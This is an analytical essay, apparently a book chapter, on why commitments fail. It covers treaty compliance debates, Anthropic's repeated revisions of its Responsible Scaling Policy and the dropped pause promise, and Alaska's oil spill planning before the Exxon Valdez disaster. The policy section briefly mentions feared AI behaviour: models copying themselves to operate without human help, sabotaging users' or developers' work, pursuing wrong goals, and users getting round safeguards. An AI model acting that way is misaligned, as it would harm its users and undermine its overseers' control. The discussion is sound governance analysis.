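Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argued that states often breach treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the staff or money to carry it out, or because social or economic conditions change before they can, rather than because they calculate that cheating will benefit them. On this view, which Downs and colleagues call managerial, the parties should solve the problem together by clarifying the text, helping the struggling government and making everyone's conduct more visible. Sanctions take a lot of resources to organise, work mainly against weak states and may start a cycle of retaliation.

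Chayes and Chayes distinguished compliance from success. They wrote that members of the whaling convention had kept fully to their quotas and that whale numbers had crashed anyway, because the quotas were too high. (Soviet fleets were later found to have hidden much of their catch, so compliance was worse than it had seemed.) They also thought that counting could not settle whether states generally keep their agreements. One reason, explained by Simmons (1998) in *Compliance with International Agreements*, is that it is unclear what should count as an occasion on which a state could have broken a rule, so a compliance rate has no clear denominator. This weakens the confident claims by both sides of the debate that compliance is high.

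The managerial account is convincing for agreements that nobody gains by breaking, such as common procedures for emergencies at sea. It also makes sense when a poor country has promised to build something it cannot afford. It explains less about overfishing by rich countries, which can pay for monitoring. It also doesn't explain much of the cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but that doesn't explain why Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced.

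Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, added that ambiguity and incapacity can be choices. Negotiators who cannot agree may write something vague so that they can announce a deal, but later talks to clarify it will then run into the same disagreement. Governments also tend to find more administrative capacity when voters are angry. If breaking a treaty brings extra funding, other members may conclude that compliance is less urgent. Downs also noted that the rarity of punishment proves little, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out.

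Both schools cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, a treaty regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators switched to an equipment rule that required tankers to keep ballast water in separate tanks from oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars could credit the new rule's transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. The switch made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case cannot show that either change would have been enough alone.

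Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had led to more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still concentrated on enforcement because, in their view, governments know more about how to threaten a penalty than about how to change each other's preferences.

### Why enforcement can also delay agreement

States have to agree on a text before they can enforce it, and *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models the two steps together. If neither side expects an agreement to be enforceable, neither has a reason to bargain seriously over its terms. A state can hold out forever, or concede everything at once with no intention of complying. An ambitious text agreed quickly may therefore be a bad sign, especially if outsiders cannot check compliance, as with the Biological Weapons Convention,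 which has no inspectors.

When both sides do expect the agreement to last, they have more reason to fight over it. Suppose cooperation produces a benefit of 1 a year. One state wants a deal that gives it 0.6 and the other 0.4, the other wants the reverse, and each loses 0.5 a year until one of them gives in. In Fearon's model, if they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

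where x and y are the first state's shares under the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. If r is 10%, the expected delay is about 1.1 years. If r is 1%, it is about 11 years. States that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but they also have more to gain by holding out for a better one.

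Strong penalties may therefore make a treaty more reliable but also delay its signing, a drawback that the tariff model leaves out. A weak agreement now may be better than a strong one in ten years if the danger is close and the weak agreement reduces it at all.

### Evidence from actual treaties

If Downs and colleagues are right, deeper treaties should have stronger enforcement. To test this, Downs and two colleagues examined 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. In his 1998 article, Downs reported a strong correlation between the strength of enforcement and the depth of cooperation (0.74, where 1 would be perfect), which is hard to reconcile with the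 view that enforcement provisions are irrelevant.

The measure of depth, which Downs called "admittedly crude", makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers used published accounts of each agreement's impact to score how much behaviour had changed since signing, not how much change the text demanded. The correlation could mean that governments attach penalties to treaties that demand more, or that penalties make treaties work better. It could also reflect changes that would have happened without any treaty, because the scores used the situation at signing as the baseline.

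A much larger body of evidence came in 2022, when Mathieu Poirier, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of the effects of treaties. They statistically pooled the results of the 82 studies with stronger methods in a meta-analysis. The title of Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the result, and Poirier answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him whether treaties work, in *Do International Treaties Work?* Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those in other fields mostly did not.

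The team also compared treaty designs and found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature negotiators could change that showed any potential to make treaties more effective. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed comparisons by policy area and type of enforcement in advance, so the researchers had not simply searched the data until something turned up.

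These findings favour the enforcement school, and the success of trade treaties fits its theory. A country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising tariffs on the offender, but it cannot sensibly respond to another government's torture of prisoners by torturing its own. Some of the human rights results were the opposite of what the treaties aimed for. York University's researchers suggested that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

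The study also partly supports the managerial school. Where treaties did have an effect, they seemed to work more through socialisation and shared norms than through long legal processes. The result on transparency is also weaker evidence against the school than it looks, because a clause that requires governments to report on themselves may reveal very little, whereas anyone who boarded the ship could see the ballast tanks.

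Nobody assigns states to treaties at random, as *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out, so self-selection is a problem here, as it was in the studies of Responsible Care. Pooling 82 studies does not remove a bias that they share. Self-selection also affects the comparison of treaty designs, because governments choose whether to accept penalties, and those that already expect to comply have the least to fear from them. If self-selection explains much of the association, adding penalties to an existing broad treaty could drive out reluctant members without changing the behaviour of those who stay.

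## How competition weakens pledges to stop

A company that worries about its own technology can promise, without a treaty and on its own terms, to stop if the work becomes too dangerous. But how much it would lose by stopping still depends on its rivals, who can keep working.

AI companies make promises of this kind in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that set out the protections required when models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies then adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had revised its own framework eight times by July 2026. In the fifth version, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause, although it had never judged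 a pause necessary up to then.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. The company defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft than the one below.

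Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote, more softly, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

The company would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's protections were not ready, the company would pause training while staff checked whether the test was too cautious. If so, they could write a new test and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused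 until the protections were in place.

Anthropic's pledge made almost no allowance for competition. Staff had to compare each model with a world with no other advanced AI, and the company wrote that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

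Anthropic's board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The company had to publish any change before it took effect, but it didn't need any outsider's consent, so the promise held only as long as the board supported it.

### Why a distant trigger makes a promise cheap

Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, and promising to pause earns it 10 in goodwill. If there is a 2% chance that it will ever have to pause, the promise has an expected cost of 2 and is worth making, even for a company that cares only about money. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is 50, and the promise leaves the company 40 worse off than having none. The company then does better to withdraw the promise if doing so would lose it less than 40 in trust, so it may withdraw even though its intentions never changed.

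A promise about a distant threshold is weak evidence that a company is serious about stopping, since an unserious company can make the same promise just as easily. The promise becomes stronger evidence only as the threshold approaches, which is also when both kinds of company have the most reason to rewrite it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pauses can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that has not stopped.

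Anthropic's revisions partly fit this pattern. The emergency exception in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had applied only when a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened it. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

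The new exception was in a footnote, and the main text still gave a much firmer impression. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) began by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

Other changes gave Anthropic more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks Level 3 security had to withstand, in the same month that Anthropic began using Level 3 protections. The company said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's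 safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

These reasons may well be good, and some revisions added duties, such as a new threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed several small breaches from the first year in a log of changes to the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy. But when the company that pays for the protections also decides which are necessary, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a correction is sensible or just convenient.

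Level 3 itself provides the strongest evidence that the promise had some force. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its newest models would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it acted as though they could. It tightened its security and added classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting this work and describes the cost to the company as reasonable. Anthropic therefore kept the promise when the trigger was close and it could afford the protections, but this does not show what it would have done if they had been too expensive.

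### Why a costly trigger may go undeclared

A threshold that forces a company to pause also gives it a reason not to conclude that it has reached the threshold. Suppose a test gives an ambiguous result. If the company reads the result cautiously, it must pause and lose 100. If it reads the result generously, it can continue, but it will lose 300 if outsiders expose that reading as unjustified. With a 20% chance of exposure, the generous reading has an expected loss of 60, which is less than the loss from pausing. The cautious reading has the smaller expected loss only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. These numbers are invented, and they are not evidence that Anthropic or any other company has misread a test.

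The incentive can work without anyone lying, because people who dread a pause may sincerely ask for stronger proof that one is necessary. An ambiguous result also protects them afterwards, much as vague wording protects the signers of a pledge.

By early 2026, Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous in this way. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

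The thresholds for AI research raised the same difficulty. Under version 2.2, a model reached the first threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work or Anthropic's, as it had promised to do for such models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

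Crossing AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause by itself. It required Level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It required security that could stop governments from stealing the model, which would have been far more expensive. Anthropic would therefore have had the strongest incentive to read results generously at AI R&D-5, where a mistake would also have mattered most.

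A company can weaken this incentive by letting outsiders judge the results, which raises the chance of exposure, or by making the trigger less expensive. In the example, if a cautious reading required only a public report that cost 40, the company would do better to choose that reading than to accept an expected loss of 60. It would then be more candid about the danger, but a report does less than a pause to contain it. Anthropic mostly chose to make the trigger less expensive.

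### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **If the required protections are not ready** | Use equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training of comparable ones | No general duty to pause |
| **Security against theft by governments** | A minimum requirement at the top AI research threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
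| **If rivals are careless** | Anthropic may lower its protections | Anthropic does not promise the stronger protections |
| **If rivals are careful** | Anthropic's own thresholds apply | Anthropic matches them, and delays its most capable models if it has to |
| **Reports on risk** | Summaries when it releases a model | A full report every three to six months |

The company kept its Level 3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also kept the official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

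Anthropic's new Risk Reports must cover all publicly released models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risks. In them, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the danger. If it argues that its models add little to the risk its rivals already create, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

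A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security and safety research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these as public goals on which the company will grade itself, not as "hard commitments". By April the company had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals measure activity rather than reduced risk, although the company then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

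Anthropic now lists what it thinks safety would require in a separate column of recommendations for the industry. At the highest threshold, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Either way, its final level of protection depends on other companies, but a company that is unsure what its rivals are doing will now tend to stay at the lower level.

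The conditions for a delay are also hard to meet. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as powerful. The second is when it needs time to catch up on safety and has strong evidence that *all* competitors who will soon have such a model can make a strong case that their own models are safe. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make that case, the chance that all four can is only 41%. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

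### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it would be the party in the two-party table that restrains itself alone. Anthropic argued that the least careful companies would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

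Anthropic gave three more specific reasons. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the regulation it had hoped for had not arrived. And one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own. As an example, Anthropic cited researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who had described security against the world's most capable hacking organisations as "currently not possible". It added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

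The RAND example supports this less well than it seems to, because it concerns Security Level 5. The minimum in the old policy corresponded to Security Level 4, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic had warned that it might need more than the minimum, but the impossibility of Level 5 does not show that Level 4 was impossible too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues instead that he sees no plausible way to achieve that kind of protection in the time available without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. By his argument, the company could have kept its promise, but only by accepting a delay he thought it should not accept.

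Whether a lone pause would help depends on how much a careful company makes its rivals safer. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 unit of risk and four rivals would add 2 units each without the benefit of its research. If that research reduces each rival's risk by 10%, it removes 0.8 units in total, slightly less than Anthropic adds, so a pause would make the world safer. If the reduction is 15%, the research removes 1.2 units and continuing is better. Pausing and continuing carry equal risk when the reduction is 12.5%.

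Nobody has measured the real figure, and the example leaves out other effects. A pause might send customers to less careful companies, while a company that keeps going may push its rivals to go faster. Any developer that considers itself the careful one can make the same argument, even if it is wrong about that, and each has a commercial interest in believing the argument.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Spence's reasoning makes this plausible, because a company that was only pretending to worry would not give up so much revenue. But Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, a company that stopped alone would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out that a pause could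 be right in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

### The dispute over broken trust

Critics of version 3.0 objected both to the loss of a protection and to Anthropic withdrawing a promise. Many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking trust, and Williams and Freund report that others also lost confidence in its commitments. The critics argued that if a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it looks unwise, it has only announced its current intentions.

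Karnofsky replied that he had never regarded a voluntary pause as the main purpose of such policies, which he had helped to devise in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to work harder on protections, try out rules that governments could later adopt and build agreement about the risks. He wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would stop whatever others did. He thought targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the classifiers were, and that the requirements for the higher levels were so far out of reach that they distorted the company's planning and its assessment of risk. He also expected staff to write more honest reports if admitting a danger no longer triggered consequences they considered unreasonable.

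This is a good argument against the old trigger, but it does not fully answer the complaint about trust. Under the 2023 text, other companies' dangerous models would be no excuse, and it allowed an exception only for extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund are less troubled by the loss of the promise partly because they think it was always conditional. That fairly describes the policy from October 2024 onwards, but it fits the first version less well, since they acknowledge that its exception was much narrower. People who read the original wording therefore had better grounds for relying on the promise than people who read the later footnote.

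Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. As they saw it, the company could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and then use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred that Anthropic drop it openly, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its own models added. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading AI company explained its decisions in such a structured way or covered internal models like this, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

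They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate protections would have brought public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. They did not expect a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release anyway to have the same effect. So even a promise that a company would never fully keep can restrain it somewhat, because outsiders can hold the company to it, and withdrawing the promise weakens that restraint.

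Anthropic's old policy was at risk of going unkept. The new one is easier to keep, but Anthropic says it is insufficient to keep the industry's risks low. Because Anthropic admits this, the new policy is not symbolic. It would become symbolic if the company, or a government that relied on it, cited compliance as proof that the danger was under control.

Williams and Freund suggested promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for others, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. These would cost far less than a pause, and outsiders could check them more easily than a judgement about a model's abilities. They also argued that, if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

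Other companies' actions may matter more than Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and Anthropic says the principles behind these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. Laws that make companies publish a framework would offer limited protection against this if they let each company decide what its framework requires.

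### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes added outside scrutiny. From version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of a Risk Report and had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. That leaves the decision with Anthropic, which noted that it had always been free to pause.

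The company had more trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. In February it set this at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers found this unclear because doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. In April the company explained that it meant the rate of progress. For instance, if AI would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean an improvement of about 81-fold. The company added that its models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

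The April definition could also be read to cover a case in which progress had not sped up. Suppose AI continues to improve ninefold a year, but would improve only threefold a year without AI tools. Two years at the slower rate would give a ninefold gain, so the tools have doubled the rate of progress. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded this case, on the grounds that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

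This is a reasonable distinction, but it means AI could be doing much of the work of improving AI without crossing the line. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and its conditional promises to delay begin to apply. These requirements are much less burdensome than the old pause, so the company has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed the line. But Anthropic still defines the line and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

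## Plans written to reassure, and why rare disasters do not expose them

Anthropic kept rewriting its policy partly because its models were approaching the thresholds. An organisation that plans for a rare disaster may not come close to one for decades, so it can keep its plan without finding out whether it could carry the plan out. The plans that Lee Clarke called fantasy documents are of this kind. Clarke studied American plans for oil spills in Alaska, a nuclear accident on Long Island and nuclear war.

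These plans came about in much the same way. Somebody demanded a plan for an event that nobody had experienced, so the planners adapted what they knew about milder events. The authorities accepted the document, and daily operations changed little.

### Two gaps behind an approved plan

Using accepted procedures protects an organisation from accusations of negligence. Meyer and Rowan suggested that people may not look closely at such plans because doing so could undo that protection. Organisations tend to rely on confidence and good faith instead.

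Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, used the term "policy–practice decoupling" for the gap that Meyer and Rowan had described, in which an organisation does not follow its policy. They contrasted it with "means–ends decoupling", in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy is not enough to achieve the goal.

Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more serious problem. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency, which pushes organisations to do what their policies require. But it is much easier to check whether a health ministry bought the masks it promised than whether those masks would stop an epidemic. Organisations respond by adding staff and procedures to monitor themselves, reforming constantly, and diverting resources from their main goals. Preparedness rankings can add to the pressure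 if they reward countries for having a plan.

Neither gap proves bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance when they knew much more than outsiders did, but when outsiders wanted conflicting things, the gap emerged without anyone planning it.

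### How Alyeska's plan won approval

Tankers began carrying oil through Prince William Sound, on Alaska's southern coast, in 1977. The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, owned by seven oil companies, ran the pipeline and the terminal at Valdez. Unusually, Alaska required the company to have a plan for oil spills, while many states left such planning to the industry.

Officials received the first drafts less than a year before the oil was due. Randy Bayliss, who supervised the area for the state's environment department, thought the terminal plan was so bad that the department should consider prosecuting Alyeska under its solid waste rules. State reviewers wanted the company to buy about 60,000 feet of boom, the floating barrier that contains oil, but Alyeska refused to buy more than 11,000 feet. The state approved the plan anyway, three days before oil entered the pipeline. That December,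 Bayliss checked the terminal's equipment against the list in the plan and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

Later reviews had similar results. In 1982 Dan Lawn, a state official in Valdez, wrote that Alyeska's answers probably satisfied the regulations on paper, but that its estimates of how fast it could recover oil were 80% too high. Six months later the department gave the plan full approval. Its letter cited a new scenario that showed "on paper" that the company could clean up a major spill.

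After the oil companies sued, a federal court struck down much of Alaska's authority over tankers, and the state had little power to make Alyeska follow its plan. The state could refuse to approve the plan, but the terminal needed an approved plan to operate, and oil supplied about 85% of the state's budget. Refusal was a weak threat because it would have been very expensive for the state.

*Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) examined the version of Alyeska's spill plan in force in 1989. The plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. It included two scenarios, a spill of 4,000 barrels and a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons), and covered the larger in about two pages. Alyeska had included the larger scenario only because state regulators insisted, and called such a spill "highly unlikely".

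The second spill was fifty times the size of the first, but Alyeska assumed the same calm sea and even less wind. It also assumed that every message would get through and that the agencies would work together smoothly. In its plan, half the oil would be recovered at sea and only 5% would remain in the environment. Clarke remarked that it would be hard to construct more favourable conditions for a clean-up.

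Alyeska assembled staff and equipment only for the most likely accident, according to GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a summary of testimony by Congress's auditors. The plan put the most likely spill from a moving tanker at 1,000 barrels, one two-hundredth of the spill in the larger scenario.

### What happened in March 1989

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in the Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), a report President Bush requested from his transportation secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, found Alyeska's larger scenario "remarkably similar" to the real accident. The company had therefore foreseen this kind of event fairly well, but the response was very different from the one it had described.

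| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Booms and skimmers reach the ship** | Within 5 hours | After nearly 15 hours |
| **Oil removed** | 50% recovered at sea, immediately or later | About 1.5% recovered, burned or dispersed in three days |
| **Chemicals for dispersing oil** | A contractor brings them from Arizona | 4,000 gallons at hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| **Weather** | Calm sea and light wind | Calm for almost three days, then winds of 70 miles an hour |
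| **Coordination** | No problems between agencies | Several plans and no workable chain of command |

The two recovery figures cover different periods, because Alyeska's 50% included oil that crews would later wash off the rocks and skim from the water. But the storm on the third night scattered the oil over more than 40 miles, and the crews never caught up with it.

Part of the failure was policy–practice decoupling. Alyeska's response barge was out of service, and its equipment was ashore. The only crew member who could operate both the forklift and the crane needed to load the barge had to switch between them. Boom did not surround the tanker until 35 hours after the grounding, according to the government record in IncidentNews' *T/V Exxon Valdez* (1989). Alyeska had also replaced its dedicated spill team with terminal workers who had other jobs.

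A prompt response would probably have failed too. Skinner and Reilly concluded that the spill was physically beyond what the booms and skimmers then used in the United States could handle. On the first evening, crews stopped skimming because they had nowhere to put the oil, although they had collected less than a tenth of one percent of it. Clarke doubted the belief, held by some people in Alaska, that faster action could have contained the slick while the water was calm. The shortages of storage and chemicals support Clarke's view. The weather is a poor excuse, because Alyeska got almost three days of the calm conditions it had assumed.

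Greed is also an incomplete explanation. Alyeska saved money by preparing for small spills, but Clarke pointed out that state regulators had approved the plan and that the Coast Guard had also become less vigilant. Clarke attributed this shared confidence partly to a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of noticing evidence that a system is safe and filtering out evidence that it might be dangerous.

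### Borrowing from milder disasters

Two months before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Alyeska dealt with a 71,000-gallon spill from another tanker. Alyeska's president later cited that response as evidence that using terminal workers for spills was the best arrangement. But the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 150 times as much oil. The earlier spill also contributed to the failure of the *Exxon Valdez* response, because after it workers had taken the equipment off the barge to clean it.

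Planners often have to reason from smaller events, which works only if what they took for granted still holds in the larger event. For example, a crew with a 10,000-gallon tank can collect all the oil from a 5,000-gallon spill, but if the spill is a thousand times larger, the tank holds only 0.2% of it.

Electricity companies similarly based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters, because they regularly dealt with storms that cut off the power (Guillén 2001, in a review of Clarke's book). Regulators also had to show that people could leave Long Island, a crowded area near New York City, if there was an accident at the Shoreham nuclear station. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes time even if they stay calm. Guillén added that emergency workers might leave their posts to look after their own families, in which case the evacuation would be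 short of staff.

Clarke and Perrow, who wrote about Shoreham together, argued that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. This makes it harder for the organisations to learn, because people who believe they already have an answer have less reason to look for one.

American planners had even less experience to draw on when they prepared for nuclear war. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, noted that the United States had not been bombed like Britain or invaded like the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Britain's experience of conventional bombs was a poor guide to nuclear ones.

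The Postal Service's plan for nuclear war covered who would replace dead managers and which vehicles would carry the mail. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, its members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. One planning document quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) estimated that survivors could manage on 2,200 calories a day for a month or more, and that this might be good for them, since a fifth of Americans were obese. The estimate may hold for a healthy population with working farms, lorries and shops, but a nuclear war would destroy many of these.

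Some plans of this sort were secret, so they cannot have been written to reassure the public. In Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, former officials describe secret plans to preserve the government, salvage the economy and rescue treasures such as the Declaration of Independence after a nuclear war. The planners may have been reassuring themselves, as Clarke and Perrow suggested, or may have thought that a small chance of saving something justified the effort. The second reason is sensible as long as nobody takes the plan as evidence that the country could survive a nuclear war intact.

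### How little quiet years prove

Nuclear war never tested the civil defence plans, and Alyeska's plan went almost twelve years without a major test. Such records are weak evidence that a plan works, although it is natural to find them reassuring. As the example of engineered pandemics showed, we learn almost nothing about a plan that might halve the risk from ten years without a disaster, and little even about a much stronger plan from twenty.

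Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year without a working plan and a 0.1% chance with one. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the plan works and that it doesn't. Twenty quiet years have a probability of 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, if the plan works, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief that the plan works should become

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82) ≈ 0.55.

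So twenty years without a disaster should raise the observer's confidence only from 50% to about 55%, even though a working plan would make the disaster ten times less likely. It would take about 240 years without a disaster to reach 90%. But a disaster in the twenty-first year would reduce confidence from 55% to about 11%.

This example overstates how much disaster-free years support the plan, because it assumes that a working plan would have prevented disasters. A plan for cleaning up oil does not stop tankers from hitting reefs, so years without a wreck give no evidence about whether the plan works, and the observer's confidence should stay at 50%.

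In practice, people in Alaska became more confident. *EVOS A Report to the President* (1989), by the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, opens with a letter from Skinner and Reilly telling President Bush that more than 8,700 safe shipments had lulled the companies, the state and the federal government. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, which investigated for the state, also found that enforcement had weakened and "complacency took root" in government and industry.

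The record was weaker evidence than it looked, even about accidents. A risk of one major spill per 8,700 voyages would mean one about every twelve years at the rate tankers were using the Sound. At that risk, there would still be a 37% chance of 8,700 safe voyages in a row. Figures from the rest of the world were more informative. Clarke noted that the shipping industry could expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons somewhere every year.

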